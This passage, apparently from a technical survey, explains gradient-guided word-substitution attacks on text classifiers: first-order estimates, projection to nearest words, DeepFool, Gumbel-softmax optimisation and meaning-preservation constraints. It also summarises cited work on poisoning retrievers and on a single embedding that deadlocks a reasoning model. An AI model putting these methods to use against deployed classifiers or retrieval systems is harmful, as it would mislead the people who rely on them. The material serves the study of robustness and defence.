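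Weighting each class by its current probability, as Combey and colleagues do for images, doesn't solve the problem here either. The neutral class starts with a probability of only 0.11, so its rise has little effect on the weighted scores, which are 8.6 for "superb" and 4.3 for "charming". Current probabilities are a poor guide when a step is long enough to reorder all the classes.

The full Jacobian is worth computing when the attacker uses the margin, because the attacker then needs a separate estimate for each class. If the attack allows several edits, "superb" could still be a good first edit, provided a later one lowers the neutral logit.

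### When the estimate fails

All these scores assume that the logits change linearly between the old word and the new one. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, write the error as a term that grows with the square of the displacement. Doubling the displacement therefore doubles the estimate but roughly quadruples the error.

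In the "dull" example, suppose the derivative with respect to the first coordinate rises by 3.5 per unit. It starts at −3 and reaches +4 at "superb", two units away. The curvature adds ½ × 3.5 × 2² = 7 to the estimated change of −5.98 in the negative logit, so the swap raises the logit by 1.02 instead of lowering it. For "drab", the same curvature adds only 0.02, so the estimate of −0.32 is almost right. The attacker would have done better with the word that sign agreement picked.

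Lei and colleagues give two reasons why the estimate works badly even for synonyms. Synonyms can lie far apart in the embedding space, and many networks contain ReLU units, which output 0 for any negative input. The derivative of such a unit is also 0 while its input is negative, so the estimate misses any change in the unit's output once the input becomes positive.

One edit can also change the effect of another. Suppose an output is tanh(x₁ + x₂), both inputs start at 0, and replacing either word raises its input by 1. The derivatives are both 1, so the estimated increase from both edits is 2. But the first edit adds only 0.76 and the second 0.20, because the function flattens out.

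Two edits can also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. If the output is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and each edit raises its input from 0 to 0.9, either edit alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 0.8. The derivatives miss this pair because they are both 0 at the start, and a greedy search that tests each edit separately on the model would miss it too.

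Under the straight-line assumption, such interactions disappear, so the attacker can find the best replacement at each position separately and make the m changes with the largest estimated gains. Lei and colleagues show that without the assumption, finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

They also show that a greedy search on true outputs achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result if the value of each extra edit only shrinks as others accumulate, as in the tanh example. They prove that this condition holds for two simplified classifiers. One is a convolutional network whose windows don't overlap, with further limits on its weights and the allowed edits. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit. The proof does not cover the full-sized classifiers they attacked.

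### How accurate are the estimates?

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared estimated and true token rankings on dense retrievers, which are search systems that match queries to passages by their embeddings. The token with the best estimate was actually the best 9% of the time, and the best token was among the top ten estimates 58% of the time. Ten tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary of 32,500 would include the best one only 0.03% of the time. The estimate is therefore very useful for making a shortlist, but unreliable for picking the best token from it.

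Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found a similar result with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model, and used token gradients to shortlist 1,024 replacements. Helpful swaps were almost equally common at every rank in the shortlist, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks.

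When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the ones with better gradient ranks helped more often. The gradient therefore separates promising tokens from unpromising ones across the whole vocabulary, but it works much less well among tokens that already look promising. It also ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting marks.

Distance between tokens seems to account for part of the error. *Faster-GCG* (2024) reports that, in attacks on a chat model, the agreement between estimated and true ranks among 64 shortlisted tokens was only 0.044, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.285 when the score penalised distant tokens.

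Xu and colleagues improved the estimate for BERT classifiers by changing its starting point. They first replace the word at position k with BERT's mask token, run the classifier, and then estimate the effect of moving from the mask to the new word w:

log p(y | w at k) ≈ log p(y | mask at k) + g_mask · (e_w − e_mask)

The first term gives the exact effect of removing the old word, so only the effect of inserting the new one is an estimate. The mask also stood in for many different words during BERT's original training, which may make it a better starting point than a particular word such as "dull". This method needs one forward and one backward pass for each position, instead of one of each for the whole text.

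The result could be checked against an exhaustive search, which tried every word in the vocabulary at every position and took an average of 720 seconds per AG News article. The faster method tests swaps in order of their estimates and stops after a set number of consecutive failures. It then tries words that have already changed the label of many other texts in the same class. For the same running time, it came closer to the exhaustive result when it started from the mask than from the original word.

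The exhaustive search also showed how easy the task is when the new word need not fit the sentence. On AG News, 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each change the label of at least 6.5% of the articles. On short film reviews, 95% of the words could each change the label of at least 12.4% of the reviews. An attack on such a classifier can therefore succeed fairly often with poor estimates, so its success rate alone is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

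### Testing candidates on the model

Because the estimate is more useful for shortlisting replacements than for choosing among them, attackers often run the model on the shortlisted candidates. HotFlip+, a version of HotFlip built by Gil and colleagues, uses the estimates to discard weak flips, then runs the toxicity classifier on the rest and keeps those that lower the toxicity score most. With a beam of 3, it needed an average of 3.2 flips per comment, compared with 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam of 10, but each attack took 2.8 times as long.

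How the attacker draws up the shortlist also matters. Su and colleagues describe a common variant of HotFlip that picks one position at random and tests the 150 tokens with the best estimates there. Their own method tests the best five tokens at each of the 30 positions in a passage, also 150 tests in total. If none helps, it moves on to the next five at each position.

The aim was to write a passage that a retriever would return among its top 20 results for unrelated queries. Against the retriever ANCE, a single passage succeeded on 80.9% of queries from one dataset, compared with 65.7% for the HotFlip variant and 31.0% for random changes. The advantage depended heavily on the retriever. Against Contriever, the figures were 92.5%, 91.1% and 80.2%, in the same order, and against one version of a third retriever, DPR, all three methods succeeded on only about 2% of queries.

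For text classifiers, Lei and colleagues use derivatives to choose positions and the model to choose words. Each round of their gradient-guided greedy search has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the target class's output with respect to each word's embedding, and score each word by the Euclidean norm.
2. Take the five highest-scoring words.
3. Build every combination of permitted paraphrases for these five words, including leaving some unchanged.
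4. Run the classifier on all the combinations and keep the one with the highest target output.

Testing combinations lets the attacker find edits that work only together, but it can require a lot of computation. With the maximum of 15 paraphrases per word, each round would have 16⁵, or about a million, combinations. Lei and colleagues report short running times, which suggests that most words had far fewer permitted paraphrases, or that their program tested fewer combinations than the printed algorithm does.

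They compared this search with two alternatives on a convolutional network. One chose replacements by the first-order estimate alone, and the other tested replacements on the model one word at a time. All three used the same lists of paraphrases. The table gives the success rate of each method when it could change up to 5% or up to 20% of the words.

| Texts | Estimate alone | One word at a time, tested | Gradient-guided, tested |
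|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake news | 9.9% / 12.8% | 26.2% / 28.4% | 39.7% / 45.4% |
| Emails (spam filter) | 0.9% / 3.4% | 5.1% / 24.9% | 12.9% / 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 4.2% / 9.1% | 12.7% / 45.0% | 20.7% / 55.9% |

Testing candidates raised the success rate in every case. The gradient-guided search was also faster than testing one word at a time, taking about an eighth to just over a third as long. Its lead over that method is partly an artefact of the experiment. Lei and colleagues left dropout on while running the classifier, which randomly switched off 5% of its units and made its outputs vary slightly for the same text. They acknowledge that this noise could hide the effect of changing one word, whereas the effect of changing five at once was easier to detect.

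The estimate alone can work better than this. Ren and colleagues' gradient baseline also used it to choose among synonyms and was far more effective against their LSTM. The two experiments used different classifiers, texts and synonym lists, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

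## What is lost when an altered vector is mapped to the nearest word?

An attacker who ranks dictionary words by the first-order estimate always ends up with a real word. Another approach is to shift the embeddings freely, as FGSM shifts pixels, and then replace each shifted vector with the closest word embedding. This replacement, called nearest-neighbour projection, lets the attacker reuse attacks designed for images, but it can also undo the shift, because the closest word is often the original.

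### The region around each word

Each word's embedding is surrounded by a region of points that are closer to it than to any other word's embedding, and mapping to the nearest word turns every point in that region into the same word. A step that stays inside the region therefore leaves the text unchanged, even if the altered vector greatly changes the classifier's output. If the step crosses the border, the whole word is replaced.

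Four words from the earlier example are "dull" at (1, 1), "drab" at (1.1, 1.1), "superb" at (3, 0.9) and "slow" at (0.8, 1.3). Raising either coordinate of "dull" lowers the negative logit, so FGSM moves the vector to (1 + ε, 1 + ε). If ε is below 0.05, the nearest word is still "dull". From 0.05 to about 1.17 it is "drab", and beyond that it is "superb".

With ε = 1, the shifted vector is (2, 2), and the predicted fall in the negative logit, to first order, is 3.2. Projection then replaces this vector with the one for "drab", for which the predicted fall is only 0.32, so nine-tenths of the predicted effect is lost.

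The borders also depend on the other words in the dictionary. If the dictionary includes "charming" at (2, 2.5), that word becomes the nearest at ε = 0.70, and no step of this kind reaches "superb".

Projection is closely related to the first-order rule. Let δ be the shift and d the displacement from the original word to a candidate. The squared distance between the shifted vector and the candidate is

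‖δ − d‖² = ‖δ‖² − 2δ · d + ‖d‖²

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the nearest word is the one with the highest value of

δ · d − ½‖d‖²

Suppose the attacker steps along g, the gradient of the quantity to be raised, so that δ = ηg, where η sets the step size. The score is then η(g · d) − ½‖d‖², which is η times the first-order estimate minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. The original word has d = 0 and scores 0, so it remains the nearest word when η is small. As η grows, the penalty matters less, and the nearest word is eventually the one with the highest first-order estimate. For "dull", g is (3, 0.2), and the nearest word changes to "drab" at η = 0.03 and to "superb" at η = 0.35.

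In many dimensions the step has to be longer, because few words lie in the direction of the derivative. If a word is at distance D and its displacement makes an angle θ with the step, it becomes closer than the original only once the step is longer than

D / (2 cos θ)

In the earlier coin-toss illustration, the best of 10,000 words moved 86 of 128 coordinates the right way. If all the coordinates move by the same amount, cos θ is about 0.34. The step must then be about 1.45 times the distance to that word before projection selects it, and at that point only about a quarter of the movement in the intended direction remains after projection.

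### The distance measure and the embedding space

Some attackers measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It can therefore select a different word than Euclidean distance does. The vector (1 + ε, 1 + ε) points in the same direction as "dull" and "drab" for every ε, so the two words always tie and no step of any size reaches "superb". A step along the derivative changes the direction and reaches "superb" at η = 0.25, sooner than with Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin lies, so adding the same vector to every embedding can give a word new neighbours, even though Euclidean distances stay the same.

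Which word is nearest also depends on the embedding space. A classifier trained only on sentiment may place "superb" near "charming" and far from "dull", while embeddings trained on general text often place words with opposite meanings close together because those words occur in similar sentences.

In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (2018), Gong, Wang and colleagues used GloVe, a public collection of about 2.2 million embeddings of 300 numbers each. Their classifiers took these vectors as input, so the derivatives were computed in the same space as the nearest-word search. They wanted a large vocabulary because it offers more words with related meanings. It also shrinks the region of vectors closest to each word, so a shorter step is enough to change a word.

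A word's closest neighbours may be related to it, but an altered vector can lie far from the original, and the word nearest to it may then be unrelated. A large vocabulary also contains many odd entries. In one film review, mapping the altered vector to the nearest word replaced "cliché" with "TahitiNut".

The search is also slow. Comparing one shifted vector with every entry takes about 660 million multiplications, and a review can have 400 words. Gong and colleagues therefore used an approximate search, which is much faster but can miss the true nearest word.

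### Accuracy before and after projection

Gong and colleagues measured the loss directly. They attacked convolutional networks on IMDB film reviews and on two sets of Reuters news reports, one with two classes and one with five. For each attack, they recorded the classifier's accuracy on the shifted vectors and again on the words that projection produced. The results for FGSM were:

| | IMDB | Reuters-2 | Reuters-5 |
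|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.87% | 98.54% | 87.01% |
| Shifted vectors (every ε tested) | 12.13% | 1.46% | 11.28% |
| After projection, ε = 0.25 | 67.70% | 96.80% | 84.62% |
| After projection, ε = 0.30 | 40.74% | 91.10% | 79.49% |
| After projection, ε = 0.35 | 19.90% | 79.28% | 71.62% |
| After projection, ε = 0.40 | 13.34% | 64.95% | 58.80% |

On the two-class tasks, the accuracies with no attack and on the shifted vectors add up to exactly 100%, as expected if FGSM changed the predicted label of every text, including those the classifier had originally got wrong. If so, the attack fully succeeded before projection.

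The figures after projection then indicate roughly how many changes survived. If right and wrong labels were equally likely to flip, about 27% of the IMDB labels and 2% of the Reuters-2 labels stayed changed at ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.40, the shares were about 98% and 35%. The gap nearly closes on IMDB only because the step is very long. Moving 300 coordinates by 0.40 each shifts a word's vector by 0.40 × √300 ≈ 6.9, compared with 4.3 at ε = 0.25.

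Gong and colleagues also tested a version of the attack, FGVM, that shifts each coordinate in proportion to its derivative instead of using only the sign. On Reuters-2, projection weakened this attack only slightly. With the largest scaling factor, accuracy was 63.49% before projection and 65.23% after. This is probably because most derivatives are close to zero, so the attack moves a few words far and barely moves the rest, which projection then restores.

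This result is almost the same as the 64.95% for FGSM at ε = 0.40 after projection, although FGSM had reduced accuracy to 1.46% on the shifted vectors. An attack's success in the embedding space is therefore a poor predictor of its success on text.

Gong and colleagues call projection "a very strong denoising process". They expect it to help the attacker as well, since important words receive larger shifts and the rest return to their original form. This reasoning holds for the proportional version but not for FGSM, which shifts every coordinate with a non-zero derivative by the same amount, so whether a word changes depends largely on how close its neighbours are. In the printed examples, FGSM replaced between 9% and 20% of the words.

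### DeepFool and its oversized steps

The image attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced looks for the shortest step to a different label. It treats the logits as straight-line functions near the current input. For the current label y and another class k, let w be the difference between the gradients of the two logits, ∇z_k − ∇z_y. The distance to the border between the classes is then

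|z_k − z_y| / ‖w‖

The attack picks the class with the nearest border and moves the input straight towards that border by the estimated distance. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats the step until the label changes. The total shift often ends exactly on the border, so the attacker multiplies it by 1.02 to cross over.

In the three-class version of the "dull" example, the negative logit is 3 and the other two are 1. The border with neutral is 0.44 away and the one with positive is 0.49 away, so DeepFool moves the vector toward neutral, to about (1.44, 1.02). The nearest word there is "drab", for which the negative logit is still well ahead, at 2.68 to 1.15. The attacker would have to move the vector about 2.4 times as far before projection selected "superb".

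The example also shows why DeepFool doesn't suit an attacker who wants a particular label, because the nearest border determines the new class. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the attack as untargeted only.

DeepFool's main advantage on images is its short step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that its changes were about a fifth as large as FGSM's on a digit classifier and about a twenty-fifth as large on GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier. On text, a step that barely crosses the border between classes will usually leave the vector closest to the original word, so the mapping returns that word.

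Gong and colleagues compensated by raising the multiplier from 1.02 to between 20 and 50. On Reuters-5, accuracy on the shifted vectors stayed at about 11.6% across these multipliers. After projection, it was 40.34% with a multiplier of 20 and 14.02% with a multiplier of 50. A step this long is far from the shortest one that reaches the border, but it keeps DeepFool's direction and its concentration on a few words. In the printed examples, DeepFool changed at most 1.3% of the words, and often a single word was enough.

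DeepFool did less well on the two-class tasks. With the largest multiplier, accuracy after projection was 47.15% on Reuters-2 and 64.16% on IMDB. Projection accounts for only part of this, because accuracy on the shifted vectors was already 44.16% and 54.53% before projection. Those figures are surprisingly high, since the attack should continue until the label changes. Gong and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but the program may have reached a limit on the number of steps.

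DeepFool and FGSM followed by projection were also the two baselines that TextBugger far outperformed.

Gong and colleagues also tried JSMA, but report only that its mechanism made it "not directly applicable" to their method. The geometry may explain why. JSMA changes one input component at a time, and here a component is one of a word's 300 coordinates. If the displacement to a neighbouring word is spread evenly over all 300, the cosine of the angle between it and any single coordinate axis is 1/√300. The attacker would then have to move one coordinate by √300/2 (almost nine) times the distance to the neighbour before projection selected that word.

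### Gaps in newer models

Two papers from 2026 measured small shifts in transformer embeddings. Their results give a sense of how far apart real tokens are, though neither study was meant to produce adversarial texts.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny, a small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate, which is what FGSM limits. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. The middle 80% of tokens had distances between 0.072 and 0.134, so few tokens have a neighbour that an attacker could reach with a tiny step.

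If the attacker also uses this measure for projection, a vector shifted by less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour always maps back to the original token. In BERT-tiny, no token can then change when ε is below 0.015, and half the tokens cannot change when ε is below 0.053. The paper's analysis uses shifts of 0.001 to 0.002, which are far too small to change a word.

In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used shifted embeddings to train the language model Llama 3.2 3B. As a check, they mapped the shifted embeddings back to tokens by cosine similarity. No token changed in any of the six tasks, which included news classification and summarisation. The original token's cosine similarity to the shifted embedding was always at least 0.07 higher than any other token's.

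Shifting embeddings can do a lot of damage without changing any tokens. In Liu and colleagues' results, a version of the model that had learned the six tasks one after another had an average score of 55.2 without an attack and 37.5 across five attacks. Four of the attacks shifted the embeddings within tight limits, but the fifth edited the text, so the lower score doesn't measure the effect of embedding shifts alone. Attacking a model is much easier for someone who can feed vectors directly into it than for someone who can only type.

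Longer shifts don't necessarily solve the problem. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised a vector placed before a reasoning model's prompt. The vector had the intended effect, but when they replaced it with the nearest token, the loss returned to roughly its value before optimisation. They conclude that the nearest token is often too far from the vector to preserve its effect.

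They tried several remedies on an 8-billion-parameter model:

- They added random noise to the vector during optimisation, so that it would still work after being moved. Optimisation succeeded even when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times that of the model's own embedding values, but projection still ruined the result.
- They projected the vector every 300 steps and then continued. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps did not become smaller.
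- They measured closeness by the sum of absolute differences or by cosine similarity, and they reduced the number of dimensions before searching. Neither approach worked.

The noise's failure is less surprising given how random noise differs from projection error. Noise is equally likely to push the vector in any direction, while projection always pulls it towards real tokens, where the intended effect may be absent. The vector could also grow, since the paper's settings allow each coordinate to move by roughly 1 in total, about 50 times the typical spread of the model's embedding values. A long vector can withstand noise because it has moved far from every token.

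Unlike an attack on a classifier, this task had no original word to stay near, and a single token had to produce the whole effect. Projection's failure here therefore doesn't mean it must fail on a review with hundreds of words, as the IMDB results at ε = 0.40 confirm.

### Projecting during the search

One alternative is to map every candidate to real tokens before measuring its effect. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the search proposes a vector for each position, finds the nearest permitted token by Euclidean distance, and runs the model on those tokens. Every measured loss therefore belongs to a real text, so no final mapping is needed that could weaken the attack.

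When an altered vector is mapped to the nearest word, derivatives can no longer guide the search. While the vector moves within one token's region, the projected text stays the same, so the loss is flat and its derivative is zero. At the border, the loss jumps. Maus and colleagues therefore used search methods that need only the loss values, but these methods take many runs. The researchers allowed up to 5,000 prompts in the search for four tokens, and 10,000 in a harder version of the task.

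One advantage of giving up derivatives is that the embedding space doesn't have to belong to the model under attack. For their text experiments, Maus and colleagues searched the 128-dimensional embedding space of a small BERT model, which is easier than searching a larger space. They wrote prompts for models that generate images and text, so their results don't show how well the method would work against a classifier.

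### Moving only towards real words

The attacker can also restrict the direction of the shift. In Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, the shift for each word is a weighted sum of directions towards other words:

r = Σₖ αₖ · dₖ / ‖dₖ‖

Here dₖ is the displacement to word k, and dividing by its length gives every direction a length of 1. The method differentiates the loss with respect to the weights αₖ. Starting from no shift, the derivative for word k is

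g · dₖ / ‖dₖ‖

which is the first-order estimate per unit of distance. In the "dull" example it is 2.99 for "superb" and 2.26 for "drab". "Superb" still comes first, but by a third instead of by a factor of almost 19, because its greater distance no longer counts in its favour.

To obtain a text, Sato and colleagues replace the word whose vector shifted most with the word that has the largest weight at that position. In one negative review, this changed "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie", and the classifier's label became positive. In another sentence, the strongest direction for "better" was towards "worse", and making that replacement would also change the correct label.

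Sato and colleagues found that unrestricted shifts barely matched the direction of any word, which made them much harder to turn into words than restricted shifts. In a task on detecting grammatical errors, the unrestricted shift for "practise" best matched the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY", whereas the restricted shift pointed to "play", the correct word.

Sato and colleagues limit their method to the ten nearest neighbours of each word because computing the directions between all pairs of words would take too long. As a result, it can never select a distant word. The shifted vector is also still a mixture of directions, so the classifier may respond differently to the single word that replaces it. They show successful examples but do not report a success rate.

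The main aim was to improve classifiers by training them on shifted vectors, and restricting the shifts didn't raise the error rate on IMDB. The error rate was 7.05% with ordinary training, 6.12% with unrestricted shifts and 6.08% with restricted ones. Shifting each word only in its single best direction gave 6.64%, so most of the benefit came from mixtures of directions that don't correspond to any word.

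*Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) starts from an ordinary gradient shift and projects it onto the directions toward nearby words that best match it by cosine similarity. It also discards shifts below a set length, so that only a few words in a text change.

### Optimising probabilities

A different approach is to optimise the probability of choosing each word. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give every position in the text a list of probabilities covering the whole vocabulary. The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

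e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ · Eⱼ

If a position has a 90% chance of "dull" and a 10% chance of "superb", the average vector is 0.9 × (1, 1) + 0.1 × (3, 0.9) = (1.2, 0.99). The probabilities can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works. The derivative with respect to πⱼ is g · Eⱼ, the same quantity that HotFlip uses. HotFlip computes it at a real text and then swaps in another word, while this attack takes many small steps and recomputes it after each one.

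On its own, averaging would create a new version of the projection problem. In the earlier example of curvature, replacing "dull" with "superb" raises the negative logit instead of lowering it. For a mixture with a share t of "superb", the change is

−5.98t + 7t²

This is lowest at t = 0.43, where the negative logit falls by 1.28. Gradient descent would converge to this mixture, but neither word alone produces that drop.

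Guo and colleagues reduce this problem with the Gumbel-softmax. Each word has an adjustable score Θⱼ. At every step, the attack adds a random number gⱼ to each score, divides by a temperature T and applies the softmax:

πⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

Suppose that after the random numbers are added, "dull" has a score of 2.3 and "superb" has 2.9. With T = 1, their probabilities are 0.35 and 0.65. With T = 0.1, they are 0.002 and 0.998, so the model receives a vector very close to that of "superb". At a low temperature, the attack therefore measures the loss close to real words, and a different word can have the highest score each time the random numbers are drawn. In the curvature example, these measurements would show that "superb" makes things worse.

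After 100 steps of optimisation, the attacker draws up to 100 complete texts from the final probabilities, stopping when the classifier gets one wrong. No step involves finding the nearest word. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. For a classifier built on GPT-2, an early language model, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 6.6% on AG News and from 93.8% to 7.6% on IMDB. Guo and colleagues didn't test a version that maps vectors to the nearest word, so it is unclear how much of this success came from avoiding that step.

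The attacker can also keep drawing texts and trying them on another model. Texts drawn from probabilities optimised on GPT-2 reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News to 8.8%, after an average of 107 tries.

The main drawback is the number of adjustable scores. A 200-token text with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens requires about 6.1 million, although most attacks change only a few tokens. Each example took about 20 seconds. The attack can replace tokens but not insert or delete them.

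Even if the attack chooses real tokens, the classifier may not receive the same ones. The attack might select "jui" and "cy", which together spell "juicy", but the classifier's tokenizer might split that word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after converting the tokens to text and splitting it again, so their results already include any loss from this mismatch.

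*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem. A language model first proposes a short list of replacements for each position. The attack optimises two sets of numbers between 0 and 1, one for whether to change each position and one for which replacement to use there. The first set must add up to no more than the permitted number of changes, and the second must add up to 1 at each position. The attack treats these numbers as probabilities, samples a text from them, and measures the loss on that text instead of on a mixture.

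On short film-review sentences, TextGrad succeeded against BERT 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.7% for Guo and colleagues' attack. It took 3.65 seconds per text instead of 11.44, and its texts scored better on an automatic measure of fluency. But it can only use words that the language model proposes. Three attacks that test replacements without using derivatives were faster, taking between 1.03 and 1.69 seconds, with success rates of 82.8% to 86.6%.

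## Do the edited texts keep their meaning and grammar?

An attacker can use derivatives to predict how a classifier will respond to an edit, but not how a person will read it. The 2016 attack, for example, replaced "I" with "Excellent" without checking grammar or meaning. Later attackers added rules to keep the edited text close to the original. Loose rules still allow many texts that people misread or find suspicious, but strict ones exclude most of the edits that would fool the classifier.

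### Three requirements

An adversarial text must keep its true label, which rules out edits such as changing "wouldn't" to "would" in the film review. Attackers usually also want the text to stay close in meaning to the original and read naturally. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) lists these as separate requirements because a text can closely resemble the original and still have a different label or make no sense.

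An edited text can fail one requirement and still meet the others. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, illustrate this with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning but keeps the grammar, while changing "compare" to "compares" breaks only the grammar. Even an exact synonym can change the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a text to be classified as Modern or Early Modern English.

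An edit can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Ren and colleagues' attack can replace the name of a person, place or organisation with the most frequent name of the same type that never appears in texts of the correct class. A world news article may then name the wrong city, so it is still world news but no longer true.

Gong and colleagues give an example in which the edit probably changes the review's correct label. A review of the film *Step Up* ended with the score "4/10". Their attack changed this to "7/10", and the classifier's label flipped. They don't explain which label number means positive, but a reader who relies on the score would change the label too.

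By the paper's own measure of quality, Word Mover's Distance, this edit is the best of the nine printed examples. The measure is the smallest total distance that the word embeddings of one text must move to match those of another. The distance here is 0.0089, compared with 0.0317 for the next best example, because the edit changed only one word in about 370, replacing one score with another that has a similar embedding.

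### What the derivatives favour

The first-order estimate has no term for meaning or grammar. It also tends to favour words that change the true label, because training makes the classifier respond to those words. In the earlier example, "superb" ranked first as a replacement for "dull".

If a classifier always agreed with human readers, any edit that changed its label would also change the true label, so following its derivatives could never produce an adversarial example. Real classifiers respond partly to words that indicate the true label and partly to accidental patterns in the training data. The attacker needs edits that exploit the accidental patterns, but the derivatives do not show which edits do so.

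Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, used a classifier's derivatives to train a second network to rewrite Yelp reviews. The training rewarded the network for misleading the classifier and for staying close to the original review. Two annotators then read a small sample of rewrites from one version of the network. They recognised the original sentiment in only 12% of them, saw the opposite sentiment in 8%, and could not judge the other 80%.

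The share of rewritten reviews that kept their original sentiment rose to 46% when the researchers aimed to make the classifier give the wrong label a probability such as 60%, rather than complete certainty. The classifier's accuracy on the rewritten reviews stayed at about 75%, so the improvement did not come from a weaker attack.

### Neighbours with opposite meanings

Restricting replacements to words with nearby embeddings doesn't guarantee that a text keeps its meaning, because opposites often occur in similar sentences and so lie close together. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold".

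A small calculation shows how an opposite can end up closer than a near-synonym. Suppose an embedding simply counts how often a word describes water, weather and tea:

| Word | Water | Weather | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| cold | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| scalding | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The cosine similarity between "hot" and "cold" is 0.96, but between "hot" and "scalding" it is 0.86. A minimum similarity of 0.9 would therefore allow replacing "hot" with its opposite but not with a near-synonym.

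When Li and colleagues designed TextBugger, they found that "better" could be the nearest neighbour of "worst" in word2vec, a widely used set of embeddings. They switched to GloVe embeddings and allowed only the five nearest neighbours, which they considered a guarantee of similar meaning. But GloVe, like word2vec, learns from the contexts in which words appear, and Xu and colleagues noted in 2021 that it gives "cheap" and "pricey" a high similarity.

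One remedy is to adjust the embeddings. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) uses lists of known synonyms and antonyms to move synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart, which takes less than two minutes on a laptop. The attacker can still compute derivatives in the classifier's own embedding space and use the adjusted space only to decide which replacements to allow.

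In the Yelp experiment, adding counter-fitted embeddings raised the share of rewritten reviews that kept their original sentiment from 46% to 64%. But the method depends on its word lists, so it may leave an antonym pair close together if neither list covers it. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) describes embeddings built from the start to separate antonyms from synonyms, which they did with an average precision of 0.66 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

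### Other rules for replacements

Taking replacements from a dictionary of synonyms avoids most antonyms, but a word's synonyms depend on its sense. Ren and colleagues took synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words. Their attack replaced "funny" with "laughable" in a review that said "this movie was funny as hell", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. The words are synonyms in some sentences, but calling a film laughable is usually an insult. Their replacement of "nuclear" with "atomic" in a news report is much less likely to change the meaning.

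Requiring a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word prevents swaps such as "Excellent" for "I". It still allows antonyms, since "good" and "bad" are both adjectives, and words in the wrong form. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with neighbours in the counter-fitted space, matches parts of speech but still turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick".

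Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker, LanguageTool, on 3,115 altered texts from TextFooler and a genetic-algorithm attack. Uses of "a" before a plural rose from 20 in the originals to 294 in the altered texts. The checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

Another rule compares the whole original text with the whole edited text. A sentence encoder turns each into a vector, and the attack rejects an edit if the cosine similarity between the vectors falls below a threshold, which TextBugger set at 0.8. But changing one decisive word may hardly affect the vector of a long text. If the encoder averaged the word embeddings, replacing one word in a 200-word review would move the average by 1/200 of the distance between the two words' embeddings, even if the swap reversed the review's verdict.

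Real encoders are more sophisticated, but Li and colleagues observed a similar pattern on two commercial services, where longer texts needed more changed words without a drop in similarity scores. They attribute this to the richer content of longer texts. A fixed similarity threshold therefore permits more edits in a long text.

To check fluency, an attacker can use a language model to estimate how probable a sentence is. Xu and colleagues' 2020 study used the score

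log P(s) / ((5 + n)/6)^0.8

where P(s) is the probability of sentence s and n is its length. Longer sentences are less probable, so the division makes lengths easier to compare. For 25 words, the divisor is 5^0.8, or about 3.6. The researchers subtracted the original's score from the altered text's, so a more negative result means a greater loss of fluency.

The researchers first tried a BERT classifier trained to identify acceptable English sentences, but it rated strings of unrelated words as very acceptable. An automatic check can therefore be as easy to fool as the classifier under attack.

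The table compares attacks on an LSTM that classified 96.8% of unaltered Yelp reviews correctly. Xu and colleagues adjusted the attacks to lower the LSTM's accuracy to a similar level. Word overlap is the BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences, and sentence similarity is a cosine multiplied by 100.

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Word overlap | Sentence similarity | Change in fluency |
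|---|---|---|---|---|
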